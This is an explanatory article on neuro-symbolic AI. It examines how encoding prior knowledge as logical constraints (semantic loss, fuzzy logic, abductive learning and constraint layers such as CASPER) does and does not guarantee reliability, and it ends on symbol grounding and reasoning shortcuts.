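# Neuro-symbolic AI and reliability: what encoding prior knowledge as constraints guarantees, and what it does not

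## Neuro-symbolic systems and the argument for trusting them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Neural networks learn to recognise patterns in raw data such as images. Symbolic methods draw conclusions from explicit rules, such as a traffic code written in logic. The name covers many designs, and researchers disagree about where the field ends. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers work up to mid-2026. It counts a system as neuro-symbolic only when symbols with a well-defined meaning take a direct part in its training or predictions, which excludes a chatbot that only looks up documents. The survey describes the goal as systems that are effective, interpretable, reliable and accountable.

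The argument for trusting neuro-symbolic systems is roughly that engineers write the safety requirements into the system as rules, so its predictions obey those rules and anyone can trace a prediction back to the rule and the facts behind it. By this argument, such a system deserves more trust than a network that offers neither property.

### What a network learns from examples

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers collect labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network gives good answers on inputs like the ones it trained on, without anyone having given it a rule.

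*The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of purely neural systems, gives a small example of how a neural network can fail. The training inputs are even numbers in binary notation, such as 0010 and 1010, and the right output is always the input itself. Anyone who looks at a few of these pairs concludes that the task is to copy. A multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network, learns the pairs easily and also copies 1110 and 1100, which were not among them. But it typically gets odd numbers wrong, outputting 1110 for 1111 and 0010 for 0011.

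The perceptron fails on odd numbers because it was trained only on even ones, which all end in 0 in binary. The unit that produces the last digit could therefore output 0 regardless of the input without ever causing an error in training. A person who sees that the other digits are copied would copy the last one too. The perceptron has separate weights for each output digit and can't carry the idea over in this way, so it copies the even half of the numbers correctly without having learned the general rule.

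The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples are drawn, and a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and use. The odd numbers in the four-digit copying task are a small example of a distribution shift. The cause of the failure is easy to see in a network this small, though the task would not be a reasonable way to judge a large model of 2026. Marcus also points to image classifiers that generally recognise school buses but fail on one lying on its side on a snowy road.

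A network can also break a rule without any distribution shift. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, note that neural networks compute probabilities over possible outcomes, some of which may violate a constraint. For example, a network that maps a camera image straight to "stop" or "go" will usually assign some probability to "go" even when a red light is in full view. Training makes that probability small on images like the training images, but not zero, and the designers have nowhere in the network to specify that it must be zero.

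### A driving system in two parts

Neuro-symbolic systems create such a place. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain the standard design with a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go, an example simplified from BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. The system decides in two steps.

First a neural network, the concept extractor, maps the image to probabilities of a few named properties. These properties are the concepts, and the two that matter here are "red light present" and "pedestrian present". Then an inference layer derives the final output, the label "stop" or "go", from the concepts together with the prior knowledge. Prior knowledge, K for short, means the rules that the engineers supply in advance as a logical formula. In this example K is a single rule:

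K = (red light ∨ pedestrian) ⇔ stop

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when". The car stops if there is a red light, a pedestrian or both, and goes otherwise.

Traffic rules refer to concepts such as "pedestrian", and nobody can write down in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. The system therefore needs an extractor to identify these concepts in the image before it can apply the rules.

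Suppose the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the values Marconato and colleagues use. If the two are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination, and K determines the label for each combination.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under K |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
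| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the car stops. The remaining 0.08 is the probability that the road is clear, in which case going is correct under K. It differs in kind from the small probability of "go" in the ordinary network, because no row here pairs a red light with "go".

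A system is compliant when its concepts and labels together satisfy the prior knowledge K, a property Marconato and colleagues call validity. Designs that enforce K every time the system runs secure compliance more firmly than those that only penalize violations during training.

The training data matter as much as the design. To teach the extractor its concepts directly, someone would have to mark every red light and every pedestrian in every training image. That work is expensive, so designers usually pair each image only with the correct label, "stop" or "go". The extractor then has to learn what a red light is from the decisions that red lights lead to.

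It does so indirectly. The training program compares the label that comes out of the inference layer with the correct one and passes the error back, through K, to the extractor's weights. For an image with the label "go" the correction is unambiguous: under K both concepts must be absent, so both probabilities should fall. An image with the label "stop" gives less away. The probability of stopping is

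P(stop) = 1 − (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(pedestrian))

and it rises when either concept's probability rises. The label leaves open which of the two should.

A symbol's grounding is the link between the symbol in the rules and what the network detects when that symbol is active. The grounding is correct when the network detects what the symbol stands for. Marconato and colleagues call a wrong grounding a reasoning shortcut if it still produces correct labels and satisfies the rules.

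### Four benefits

Marconato and colleagues list four advantages of systems built this way. The first is performance, though here the systems only match their rivals. The extractor is a full deep network, so it processes raw images as well as any other, and training adjusts the whole system at once. Ordinary networks lack the other three advantages.

The next benefit is compliance, which means that predictions obey K. Some designs guarantee this even for inputs unlike those seen in training. The paper calls compliance essential wherever predictions have to respect safety or structural constraints.

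An extractor that recognises red lights and pedestrians can also be reused with rules other than the one it was trained with. In the paper's example, engineers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. They rewrite K and keep the network. Tools that formally check whether a car always stops for pedestrians can use the same concepts. So can a shield, a component that compares each proposed action with a formal rule and blocks or replaces those that break it.

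The fourth benefit is interpretability. A user can inspect the predicted concepts and follow the label back to them through the rules, a property called traceability. With the numbers above, the system decides to stop because a red light is probable, and a user who sees that there is no red light can correct the system at that point.

Marconato and colleagues add that reuse and interpretability depend on correct grounding, because a concept with the wrong meaning is of little use in a new task and leads to a false explanation.

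### Where the hope came from

*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) divides the history of AI into three waves: knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, which were well-founded but inefficient; data-driven neural networks from the 2010s, which were efficient but unsound; and neuro-symbolic systems, which are meant to combine the two. Supporters of the first two approaches mostly argued with each other for a long time. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* briefly recounts a year of arguments on Twitter that Marcus started in December 2018. They ended on 23 December 2019 in a public debate between Marcus and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

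Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, credit the debate between Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio with a surge of interest in hybrids, and quote both positions. Marcus thought it unrealistic to expect one monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning. Bengio replied that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework". However, according to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. The machine learning of the day also seemed weak to both of them beyond its training distribution, and Marcus's 2020 paper quotes an article by Bengio and co-workers on this point.

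Marcus centred his case on reliability. Two months after the debate, he wrote that people should not trust an AI they cannot count on to behave reliably, although he added in a footnote that reliability alone does not earn trust. At the end of 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's *Neurosymbolic AI* tied the field's programme to public worries at the time about trust, safety, interpretability and accountability. They also returned to the copying task. They argued that once engineers know a network computes f(x) = x, it makes sense to hand the calculation to a symbolic procedure, which is exact and works for any x. A symbolic rule for copying has no training distribution, so it handles odd numbers as well as even ones. Much of the hope that rules will help under distribution shift rests on this observation. *Why doesn't AI work very well*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, makes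 the same claim about the relation "larger than". It says that a system that has extracted the rule applies it correctly to any magnitudes, including ones that did not appear in training.

Today the claim has backers in universities, industry and government. Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic methods the most promising path for applications that need structured knowledge, explainability and trustworthiness, but warn against treating them as a magic solution for trustworthiness. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a trade-press account of what two companies hope to sell, describes a joint effort by Oxford Semantic Technologies and Ignite by FORVIA HELLA to put traffic law into machine-readable form and pair it with AI that can explain its decisions. *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*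 (Penn State, 2026) presents a project with US Department of Energy funding that joins neural networks to a map of engineering rules. If the network spots tiny holes in a weld, the system is meant to trace the likely cause to a setting such as the electrode's travel speed and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check. The team is still building and testing it.

Some prominent researchers doubt the neuro-symbolic approach. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake" because methods that rely on data and computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-coded knowledge. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has called neuro-symbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn. But the same article reports a survey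 in which most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

That survey, from 2025, asked about capability rather than reliability, and recent advocates have begun to separate the two. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) assumes powerful neural models and argues that rules can add efficiency, constraints, certification and meaningful explanations. This position is stronger than the one Marcus took in 2019 because it still holds as networks improve. Even if a network chooses correctly at almost every red light, its maker may be unable to guarantee that it never chooses wrongly.

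### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from rules to reliability needs four premises.

1. **Engineers can enforce the rules on the system's outputs.** Whenever the extractor reports a red light, the car's output is "stop", without exception. Marra and colleagues separate this sharply from encouraging compliance during training, which leaves room for trade-offs.

2. **The symbols mean in the model what they mean to us.** The concept "red light" is active when there is a red light ahead and inactive when there is none. Otherwise the car can follow K to the letter and respond to the wrong things.

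3. **Both still hold when inputs or tasks change.** The car has to obey its rules and recognise its red lights in fog, in a city with unfamiliar signals, and after an engineer has rewritten K for emergency vehicles. For Marra and colleagues, better generalisation from explicit rules is a research hypothesis, with encouraging results in structured settings.

4. **The rules state what we actually need.** A formal statement of what a system is required to do is its specification. K covers red lights and pedestrians, and the argument assumes that a car which stops exactly for those two behaves as its passengers and everyone else on the road need it to.

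If all four premises hold, the car stops when it should, on both familiar roads and roads it never trained on. The traceability claim also depends on the second premise, because "it stopped for a red light" explains the decision only if the symbol stood for a red light.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. A proof can settle whether the software can ever output "go" while its own red-light concept is active. What that concept responds to depends on what the network learned, so researchers have to test it on images whose contents they know, and test it again when conditions change. The fourth premise is about whether a formula matches what people want from a car, and no measurement inside the system can settle that.

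## Compliance: how rules are built into a network's predictions

Networks that learn only from examples can break obvious rules very often. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often on 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and labelled each box from a list of 41 items, such as "cyclist", "turn left" and "red traffic light". The researchers wrote 243 logical rules that hold for every box in the videos. Most of the rules exclude a pair of items, such as a traffic light being red and green at once. Others tie actions to road users, such as the rule that only a pedestrian or a cyclist can be crossing. Since each item can be marked yes or no, there are about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, of which only about five million satisfy all the rules.

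Researchers trained six then state-of-the-art video models on the boxes without the rules. At every threshold they used to turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, more than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one rule, and most broke about two. All six models sometimes predicted that a traffic light was both red and green. Higher accuracy did not always mean better compliance, since one of the more accurate models broke more rules than a less accurate one.

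How often a plain network breaks the rules varies by dataset. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025), such a network broke them in at most 0.1% of its predictions on seven of 11 datasets, and in 10% to 20% on the other four. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic methods wherever constraints are hard and violations have serious consequences, recommends that benchmark designers publish a violation rate alongside accuracy.

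Engineers can use the rules to lower this rate during training, as an extra source of correction, and during use, as a restriction on what the system can output.

### Adding up the cases that fit

The calculation that gave the car a 0.92 probability of stopping is an instance of a general method. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built a programming language around it. The programmer writes the rules as a logic program, and neural networks supply the probabilities of some of its facts. Marconato and colleagues give the general formula for systems of this family:

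p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) × Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} × p(c | x)

Here x is the input, y is a label and c is one complete assignment of the concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian". The extractor supplies p(c | x), the probability of that assignment. The term in braces equals 1 if c and y together satisfy K, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all assignments, and Z rescales the results so that the label probabilities add up to 1.

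For the label "stop", the sum includes only the three assignments whose probabilities add up to the car's 0.92. Z equals 1 in this example because K gives each assignment exactly one label.

Training raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The formula also determines how the correction is divided between the concepts. When the correct label is "stop", p(stop) grows by 0.8 per unit increase in the red-light probability (one minus the pedestrian's 0.2) and by 0.1 per unit increase in the pedestrian probability (one minus the red light's 0.9). The training signal is therefore eight times stronger for the concept the network already favours, whether or not that concept is the right one.

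Rounding each concept separately can produce an output that breaks K. Suppose the extractor gives both concepts a probability of 0.4. Then p(stop) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the car stops. But both concepts are below one half, so a dashboard that rounds them separately would show "no red light, no pedestrian, stop", which breaks K. The formula guarantees compliance for assignments and labels taken together, so software that reports the concepts has to choose them jointly with the label.

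### The rule as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use nearly the same sum in a different place. They imagine drawing yes-or-no values at random according to the network's output probabilities, and ask how likely the draw is to satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a system with concepts and labels, Marconato and colleagues write it as

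SL = −ln Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} × p(c | x)

With the car's numbers, the semantic loss is −ln 0.92, about 0.083, for the label "stop" and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, for the label "go". The training program multiplies this loss by a weight that the engineer chooses and adds the result to the ordinary loss. The semantic loss is zero when an output satisfies the rule with certainty, and logically equivalent ways of writing the rule always give the same loss.

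Such a penalty can help a network learn when few labels are available. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled images, they applied only the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy was 98.4%, against 78.5% for the same kind of network trained on the labelled images alone. When all the labels were available, the rule made practically no difference.

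The formula for the semantic loss closely resembles DeepProbLog's, and according to Marconato and colleagues, the two methods have the same effect on the extractor if training reaches its optimum. The difference is that a network trained with the semantic loss predicts the label directly and doesn't use K after training. This makes the network fast and small in use, but it also means that nothing stops it from outputting "go" with a red light in view.

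### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks replace probabilities with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. In the common product version, "a and b" has the value a × b, and "a or b" has the value a + b − a × b. For "red light or pedestrian" this gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same number as before. Training minimises one minus the degree to which K is satisfied, which is 0.08 for an image labelled "stop".

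Fuzzy values stop matching probabilities when a rule mentions the same concept twice. "Pedestrian or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian", but its fuzzy value is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36 instead of 0.2. So the penalty depends on how an engineer writes the rule, a weakness that both Xu and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues point out. The penalty also depends on the choice of fuzzy logic. The Łukasiewicz version adds the two values and caps the result at 1, so "red light or pedestrian" counts as completely true even when the extractor gives each of them 0.5, the value for maximum uncertainty.

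Unlike the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks still use K after training. They take the most probable assignment of concepts and choose the label that fits it best. This works in the car example because every assignment has a label that fits. But K may also contain a rule about the concepts alone, such as that a light is never both red and green. If the most probable assignment breaks that rule, no choice of label can correct the violation.

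### Working backwards from the label

Abductive learning starts from the correct label and asks which concepts could have led to it. For each training example the program finds the assignment closest to the network's own prediction that produces the correct label under K:

ĉ = the assignment c′ that minimises d(c̄, c′), subject to (c′, y) ⊨ K

Here c̄ is the network's most probable assignment and d is a distance, such as the number of concepts that differ. The network then trains on ĉ as if an annotator had supplied it.

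The label "stop" is still ambiguous here. If the network detects neither a red light nor a pedestrian, switching on either concept repairs the prediction at a distance of one. In use, the system predicts the concepts first and then derives the label from them with K, so its output complies with K, as DeepProbLog's does.

Abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks don't have to add up all the assignments, which can save a great deal of time, but Marconato and colleagues note that both are more likely to settle on a poor solution during training. Abductive learning can also use any solver for its reasoning step, while the other methods need a formula whose slope the training program can calculate.

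### Layers that remove the forbidden outputs

A constraint layer sits at the end of the network and makes rule-breaking outputs impossible whenever the system runs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define theirs as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c_K(x, y) / Z(x)

In this formula, y is a complete set of outputs and q is the network's own probability for that set. The factor c_K is 1 if the set satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

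A network might give the same traffic light a probability of 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", treating the two as independent. A threshold of 0.5 would then label the light both red and green.

| Red | Green | Network's probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.48 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.32 | 0.615 |
| no | yes | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| no | no | 0.08 | 0.154 |

The forbidden row was the most probable one. Removing it leaves 0.52 of the probability, and dividing each remaining row's probability by 0.52 gives the last column. The system reports a red light. In this example q treats the outputs as independent, but the layer of Ahmed and colleagues can also represent correlations between them.

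*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes CCN+ as a layer that modifies the network's outputs to fit the requirements, together with a loss that accounts for the layer during training. The layer processes the outputs in order and clamps each one to the interval the rules allow. For example, if it accepts 0.8 for "red", the rule against red and green together caps "green" at 0.2.

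*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) also processes outputs in order, but handles outputs with several possible values. At each step, its layer keeps the network's most probable value if the rules allow it. Otherwise, it changes the probabilities just enough to make the most probable permitted value rank first. In the paper's example, the rules require a shape to be yellow, but the network assigns yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the 0.5 to 0.395 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. Before the system is used, a program finds the early choices that would leave a later output with no permitted value and adds rules that exclude them.

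Other layers constrain numerical outputs. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, present the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) for networks that generate artificial tables of data, such as patient records. One of their sample rules is that a patient's maximum haemoglobin must be at least as high as the minimum. Suppose the network produces a minimum of 14 and a maximum of 13. If the minimum comes first in the chosen order, the layer keeps it and raises the maximum to 14, the nearest allowed value. The rules can include "or" and "if", so the allowed values may form several separate ranges. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, build a layer for rules that are linear in the outputs and may change with the input, and prove that the outputs satisfy these rules for every input.

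### Why a penalty promises nothing on new inputs

The proofs behind constraint layers don't rely on training data. The formula of Ahmed and colleagues multiplies the network's probability for each output, q, by c_K, which is zero for forbidden outputs, so it removes them whatever the value of q. Fog, an unfamiliar city or a broken camera can change q but not c_K, so the outputs still comply with the constraints when conditions change.

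A penalty only shapes the network's weights, using the training examples. Marconato and colleagues point out that a network trained with the semantic loss is guaranteed to follow the rules only if the loss reaches exactly zero, and even then only on the training examples. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained their six video models with three fuzzy penalties at three strengths. Accuracy often rose a little, but the number of rule-breaking predictions never fell significantly. Ahmed and colleagues found that networks trained with the semantic loss still produced broken paths on a route-finding task.

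Konathala and colleagues tested the CASPER layer on maps from the video game Warcraft II. The network had to find the shortest route from the top left corner to the bottom right, with distance weighted by terrain. A route counted as valid if it was connected, stayed on the map and reached the goal. On a 12 × 12 grid, a standard image network, ResNet-18, produced valid routes for 62.5% of maps, and the same network with the CASPER layer did so for all of them. When the researchers trained a network with the layer and then removed it, the figure fell to 60.5%, no better than for the network that never had it. When they added the layer only after training, every route was valid and 78.3% were the shortest, against 78.7% with the layer in place throughout.

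In this experiment, the network learned almost nothing about validity from training with the rules. All the compliance came from the layer when the model was used. A company can therefore add such a layer to an existing model without retraining it. Being told that a model "was trained with safety rules" is not enough to know that it will follow them, because the phrase fits both designs and only the one with the layer guarantees compliance.

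### What exact reasoning costs

The driving example has two concepts and four assignments. With 41 yes-or-no concepts, as in the road videos, the sum would have 2.2 trillion terms, and each further concept would double that number. Adding up the weights of all assignments that satisfy a formula is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

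The usual way out is to compile the rules once into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. For the car, the circuit uses the fact that it stops either because there is a red light, or because there is no red light but there is a pedestrian:

p(stop) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The saving is trivial with two concepts. But if the car had to stop for any of 20 hazards, it would have to stop under 1,048,575 assignments, while a circuit that checks one hazard after another needs only about 20 steps. Evaluation time grows in proportion to the circuit's size, and some rules have no small circuit. Marra and colleagues warn that compilation can produce an exponentially large circuit, in which case memory runs out before training begins.

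Finding a compliant output close to the network's own can also be hard. Giunchiglia and colleagues show that deciding whether a legal prediction exists within a given number of changes is NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every case. Yet a standard solver repaired their predictions in about a millisecond each under all 243 rules. Worst-case results describe the hardest formulas of a kind, and the rules that engineers write for traffic lights are often much easier to solve.

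When exact reasoning is too slow, researchers approximate it. Scallop, another programming framework, keeps only the k most probable ways of proving a label. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with the exhaustive search that DeepProbLog needs. In the driving example, k = 1 would give a stopping probability of 0.9, based on the red light alone. A-NeSI trains a second network to estimate the sum, and CTSketch stores the whole rule as a compressed table of numbers. Marra and colleagues also describe algorithms that can stop early and return bounds on a probability. After checking the two most probable assignments, such an algorithm would place p(stop) between 0.90 and 1, which is precise enough for the car to decide to stop.

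Bounds of this kind are still certain, but the other shortcuts give up the guarantee, as Konathala and colleagues showed when they compared methods on the Warcraft maps. They allowed each method five seconds per training example. In the table, "valid" is the share of maps for which the predicted route is valid, and "cheapest" is the share for which it is the best possible route.

| Method | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
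|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no rules | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepProbLog (exact) | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer (exact) | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ (exact) | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop (approximate) | 66.1% | 63.6% | timed out | timed out |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
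| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

CASPER is fast because it fixes one output at a time, without revising earlier ones, instead of computing the sum. In the worst case it is still slow, because the time its preparatory step takes grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that any one output depends on. That number stays small when the rules concern neighbouring squares on a map, but it would be large if they tied every output to every other.

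All of CASPER's routes on the large maps are valid, but only one in eight is optimal (last column). A similar gap appeared when the task was to read and add two handwritten 100-digit numbers. CASPER's answers always obeyed the rules of addition, but only 13.8% were right. Correctly adding misread digits gives a wrong sum, and even a network that reads single digits with 99.5% accuracy would get all 200 right only about 37% of the time. DeepSoftLog, an approximate method with a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits, did better, with 28.0%.

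### What happens to accuracy

Removing impossible answers sometimes makes a system more accurate, depending on how the system chooses replacements and how much the network had already learned.

On the road videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues first repaired each rule-breaking prediction with as few changes as possible, which slightly lowered the accuracy of all six models. If a network reports that a traffic light is both red and green, deleting either colour is a single change, so a solver that only counts changes may delete the correct colour. The researchers then counted a change more heavily if it affected an item that the model usually predicts well, and accuracy no longer fell. Their best system combined such a repair with a fuzzy-logic penalty during training. It raised the underlying model's detection score from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100 and cut the share of rule-breaking predictions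 from at least 92% to zero.

Eliminating rule violations raised accuracy by only about one point, and the system still did badly at the task. Most of its errors must have been predictions that the rules allowed, such as a cyclist reported as a pedestrian, which no rule about admissible combinations can catch.

Results were more encouraging for generated tables. Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five kinds of generator on five datasets. Without the DRL layer, between 7% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one rule, and the rate was above half in 13 of the 25 cases. For a dataset of house sales, where the rules included minimum prices for certain postcodes, every row from all five generators broke a rule. With the layer, no generated row broke a rule in any of the 25 cases. The researchers also trained classifiers on the generated rows and tested them on real data. In 19 of 20 comparisons,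 the classifiers scored higher on F1, a common measure of accuracy, when the generator had the layer.

An alternative to the layer is to generate rows without constraints and discard the illegal ones. This made the data less useful in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and on the house sales data it produced nothing in 24 hours because none of the generated rows were legal. By comparison, the layer added little time, raising the average for 1,000 rows from 0.05–0.15 seconds to 0.10–0.22 seconds.

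*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026), a controlled study from November 2026, reports less favourable results for the layers. It uses a program that generates rules and data that obey them, so the effect of tightening the rules can be measured. The study compares a plain network with three alternatives. The first had a CCN+ layer. The second passed its output to an exact solver, which replaced any answer that broke the rules with the nearest one that obeyed them. The third had no access to the rules, but predicted its outputs one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict the next. The table gives each alternative's change in accuracy compared with the plain network, in percent, and the violation rates of the two networks that had no guarantee of obeying the rules.

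| Rule clauses per output | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential network | Violations, plain | Violations, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 4 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

The CCN+ layer hardly helped and seems to have done some harm with the tightest rules, though the uncertainty on its figures is about as large as the effects. The DRL layer, tested on numerical outputs, increased the average error, while exact repair reduced it. DRL's preparatory step also timed out once the rules exceeded two clauses per output.

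The same layer can improve artificial tables and worsen predictions, probably in part because the tasks differ. A generated row has to look plausible, and many different rows will do, whereas a prediction has one right answer. The order of correction also matters. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that their layer changes each value as little as possible given the values before it, but this doesn't necessarily minimize the change to the whole output. If the first value is wrong, the layer keeps it and changes the others to fit. The exact solver considers all the outputs at once, so it can change the first one instead. Buleshnyi and colleagues also suspect that correcting values one at a time is a cause.

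In their results, as with the handwritten digits, rules helped most when examples were scarce. Exact repair improved accuracy by 6.1% with 400 training examples, but by only 1.7% with 16,000. At that larger size, CCN+ scored 1.3% below the plain network. Someone who wants rules mainly for accuracy may do better to collect more data.

The sequential network is the best argument against building in rules at all. It was the most accurate system in every row of the table, and it learned the rules from the data so well that it rarely broke them. But a violation rate of 1.12% still means about 112 violations in 10,000 predictions, and that was on the same kind of data it was trained on. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does. A wrong tag on a photograph does little harm, while a prescription that combines two incompatible drugs can kill someone. *Position* argues that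 purely neural solvers keep breaking constraints outside their training distribution, even with more computing time per answer. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest letting the sequential network predict and having an exact solver repair the few answers that break the rules.

### A car that always stops

The evidence supports the first premise when the rules are explicit and a layer or solver can handle them in the time available. Engineers can then make it impossible for a system to output anything that breaks the rules. Konathala and colleagues have shown that this works on problems that earlier exact methods could not handle.

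But a network can easily comply with a rule even when it misclassifies what is in the image. For example, an extractor might report a red light with probability 1 in every image, including pictures of an empty road. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0 × (1 − P(pedestrian)) = 1, so the car always stops. The predictions never break K, because they always include both a red light and a stop. A constraint layer would change nothing, and the semantic loss for "stop" would be −ln 1 = 0.

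Training would normally prevent this failure, because the images labelled "go" would produce very large losses, but nobody supplies the correct label on the road. If dirt on the lens made the extractor detect red everywhere, a monitor that counted rule violations would report none while the car blocked traffic. The 243 rules for the road videos allow the same kind of failure, because a program could satisfy all of them by copying one description that obeys the rules from the training data and attaching it to every box in every video.

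Marconato and colleagues state that compliance is built into such systems and doesn't depend on which concepts they predict. The guarantee therefore holds even in fog and unfamiliar cities, but it doesn't show whether there was a red light.

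## Grounding: how a system can obey the rules with the wrong concepts

The words "red light" and "pedestrian" in the rule K play no part in the calculation. An engineer could rename the two concepts A and B, write the rule as (A ∨ B) ⇔ stop, and get the same outputs from the same weights. The second premise of the argument for reliability is that A is active when there is a red light and B when there is a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out that people tend to take this for granted, because in ordinary logic programming the programmer decides what a symbol means. In a neuro-symbolic system, a symbol's meaning depends on what the network has learned.

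### The symbol grounding problem

This difficulty predates these systems. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how symbols can mean anything to a machine that handles them only by their shape. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so looking them up never connects them to things in the world. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary, but Harnad thought this impossible for someone with no first language. The rule K has the same limitation as the dictionary, because it relates "red light" to "stop" without indicating what a red light looks like.

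Harnad's proposed solution resembles the driving system. A neural network learns which visual features set a category apart, the category gets a name, and rules combine the names to describe new categories. If a system can recognise horses and stripes, the description "horse with stripes" is enough for it to identify the first zebra it sees.

In Harnad's scheme, however, the network learns names from feedback on images, as when someone shows it a horse and supplies the word "horse". The driving network, trained on labels alone, receives "stop" as the correct answer but never "pedestrian". In Harnad's example, this would be like showing a learner many animals, saying only "zebra" or "not a zebra" each time, and expecting one detector to end up responding to horses and the other to stripes.

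### Wrong concepts, same loss

Suppose a trained extractor has its two concepts the wrong way round, so that its "pedestrian" output responds to red lights and its "red light" output to pedestrians. For an image where the correct extractor gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", this one gives 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of stopping is

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.92

which is the same as before. The training loss depends only on this probability, so it is unchanged too. This is true of every image, because exchanging the two factors never changes their product. The training program changes weights only to lower the loss, so it has no basis for preferring the correct extractor.

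Merging the two concepts works just as well as swapping them. The table shows what three extractors report for each kind of scene.

| Scene | Correct | Swapped | Merged | Label in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty road | neither | neither | neither | go |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | red light | stop |

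Training can easily drift into the merged version, because the correction is stronger for the concept the network already favours. Suppose an image contains only a pedestrian, and a barely trained network gives 0.5 for "red light" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". The correct label, "stop", then pushes "red light" up faster. If "red light" climbs to 0.99, the signal for "pedestrian" shrinks to 0.01 (one minus 0.99). The network now reports the pedestrian as a red light, and almost nothing in its training pushes it to change.

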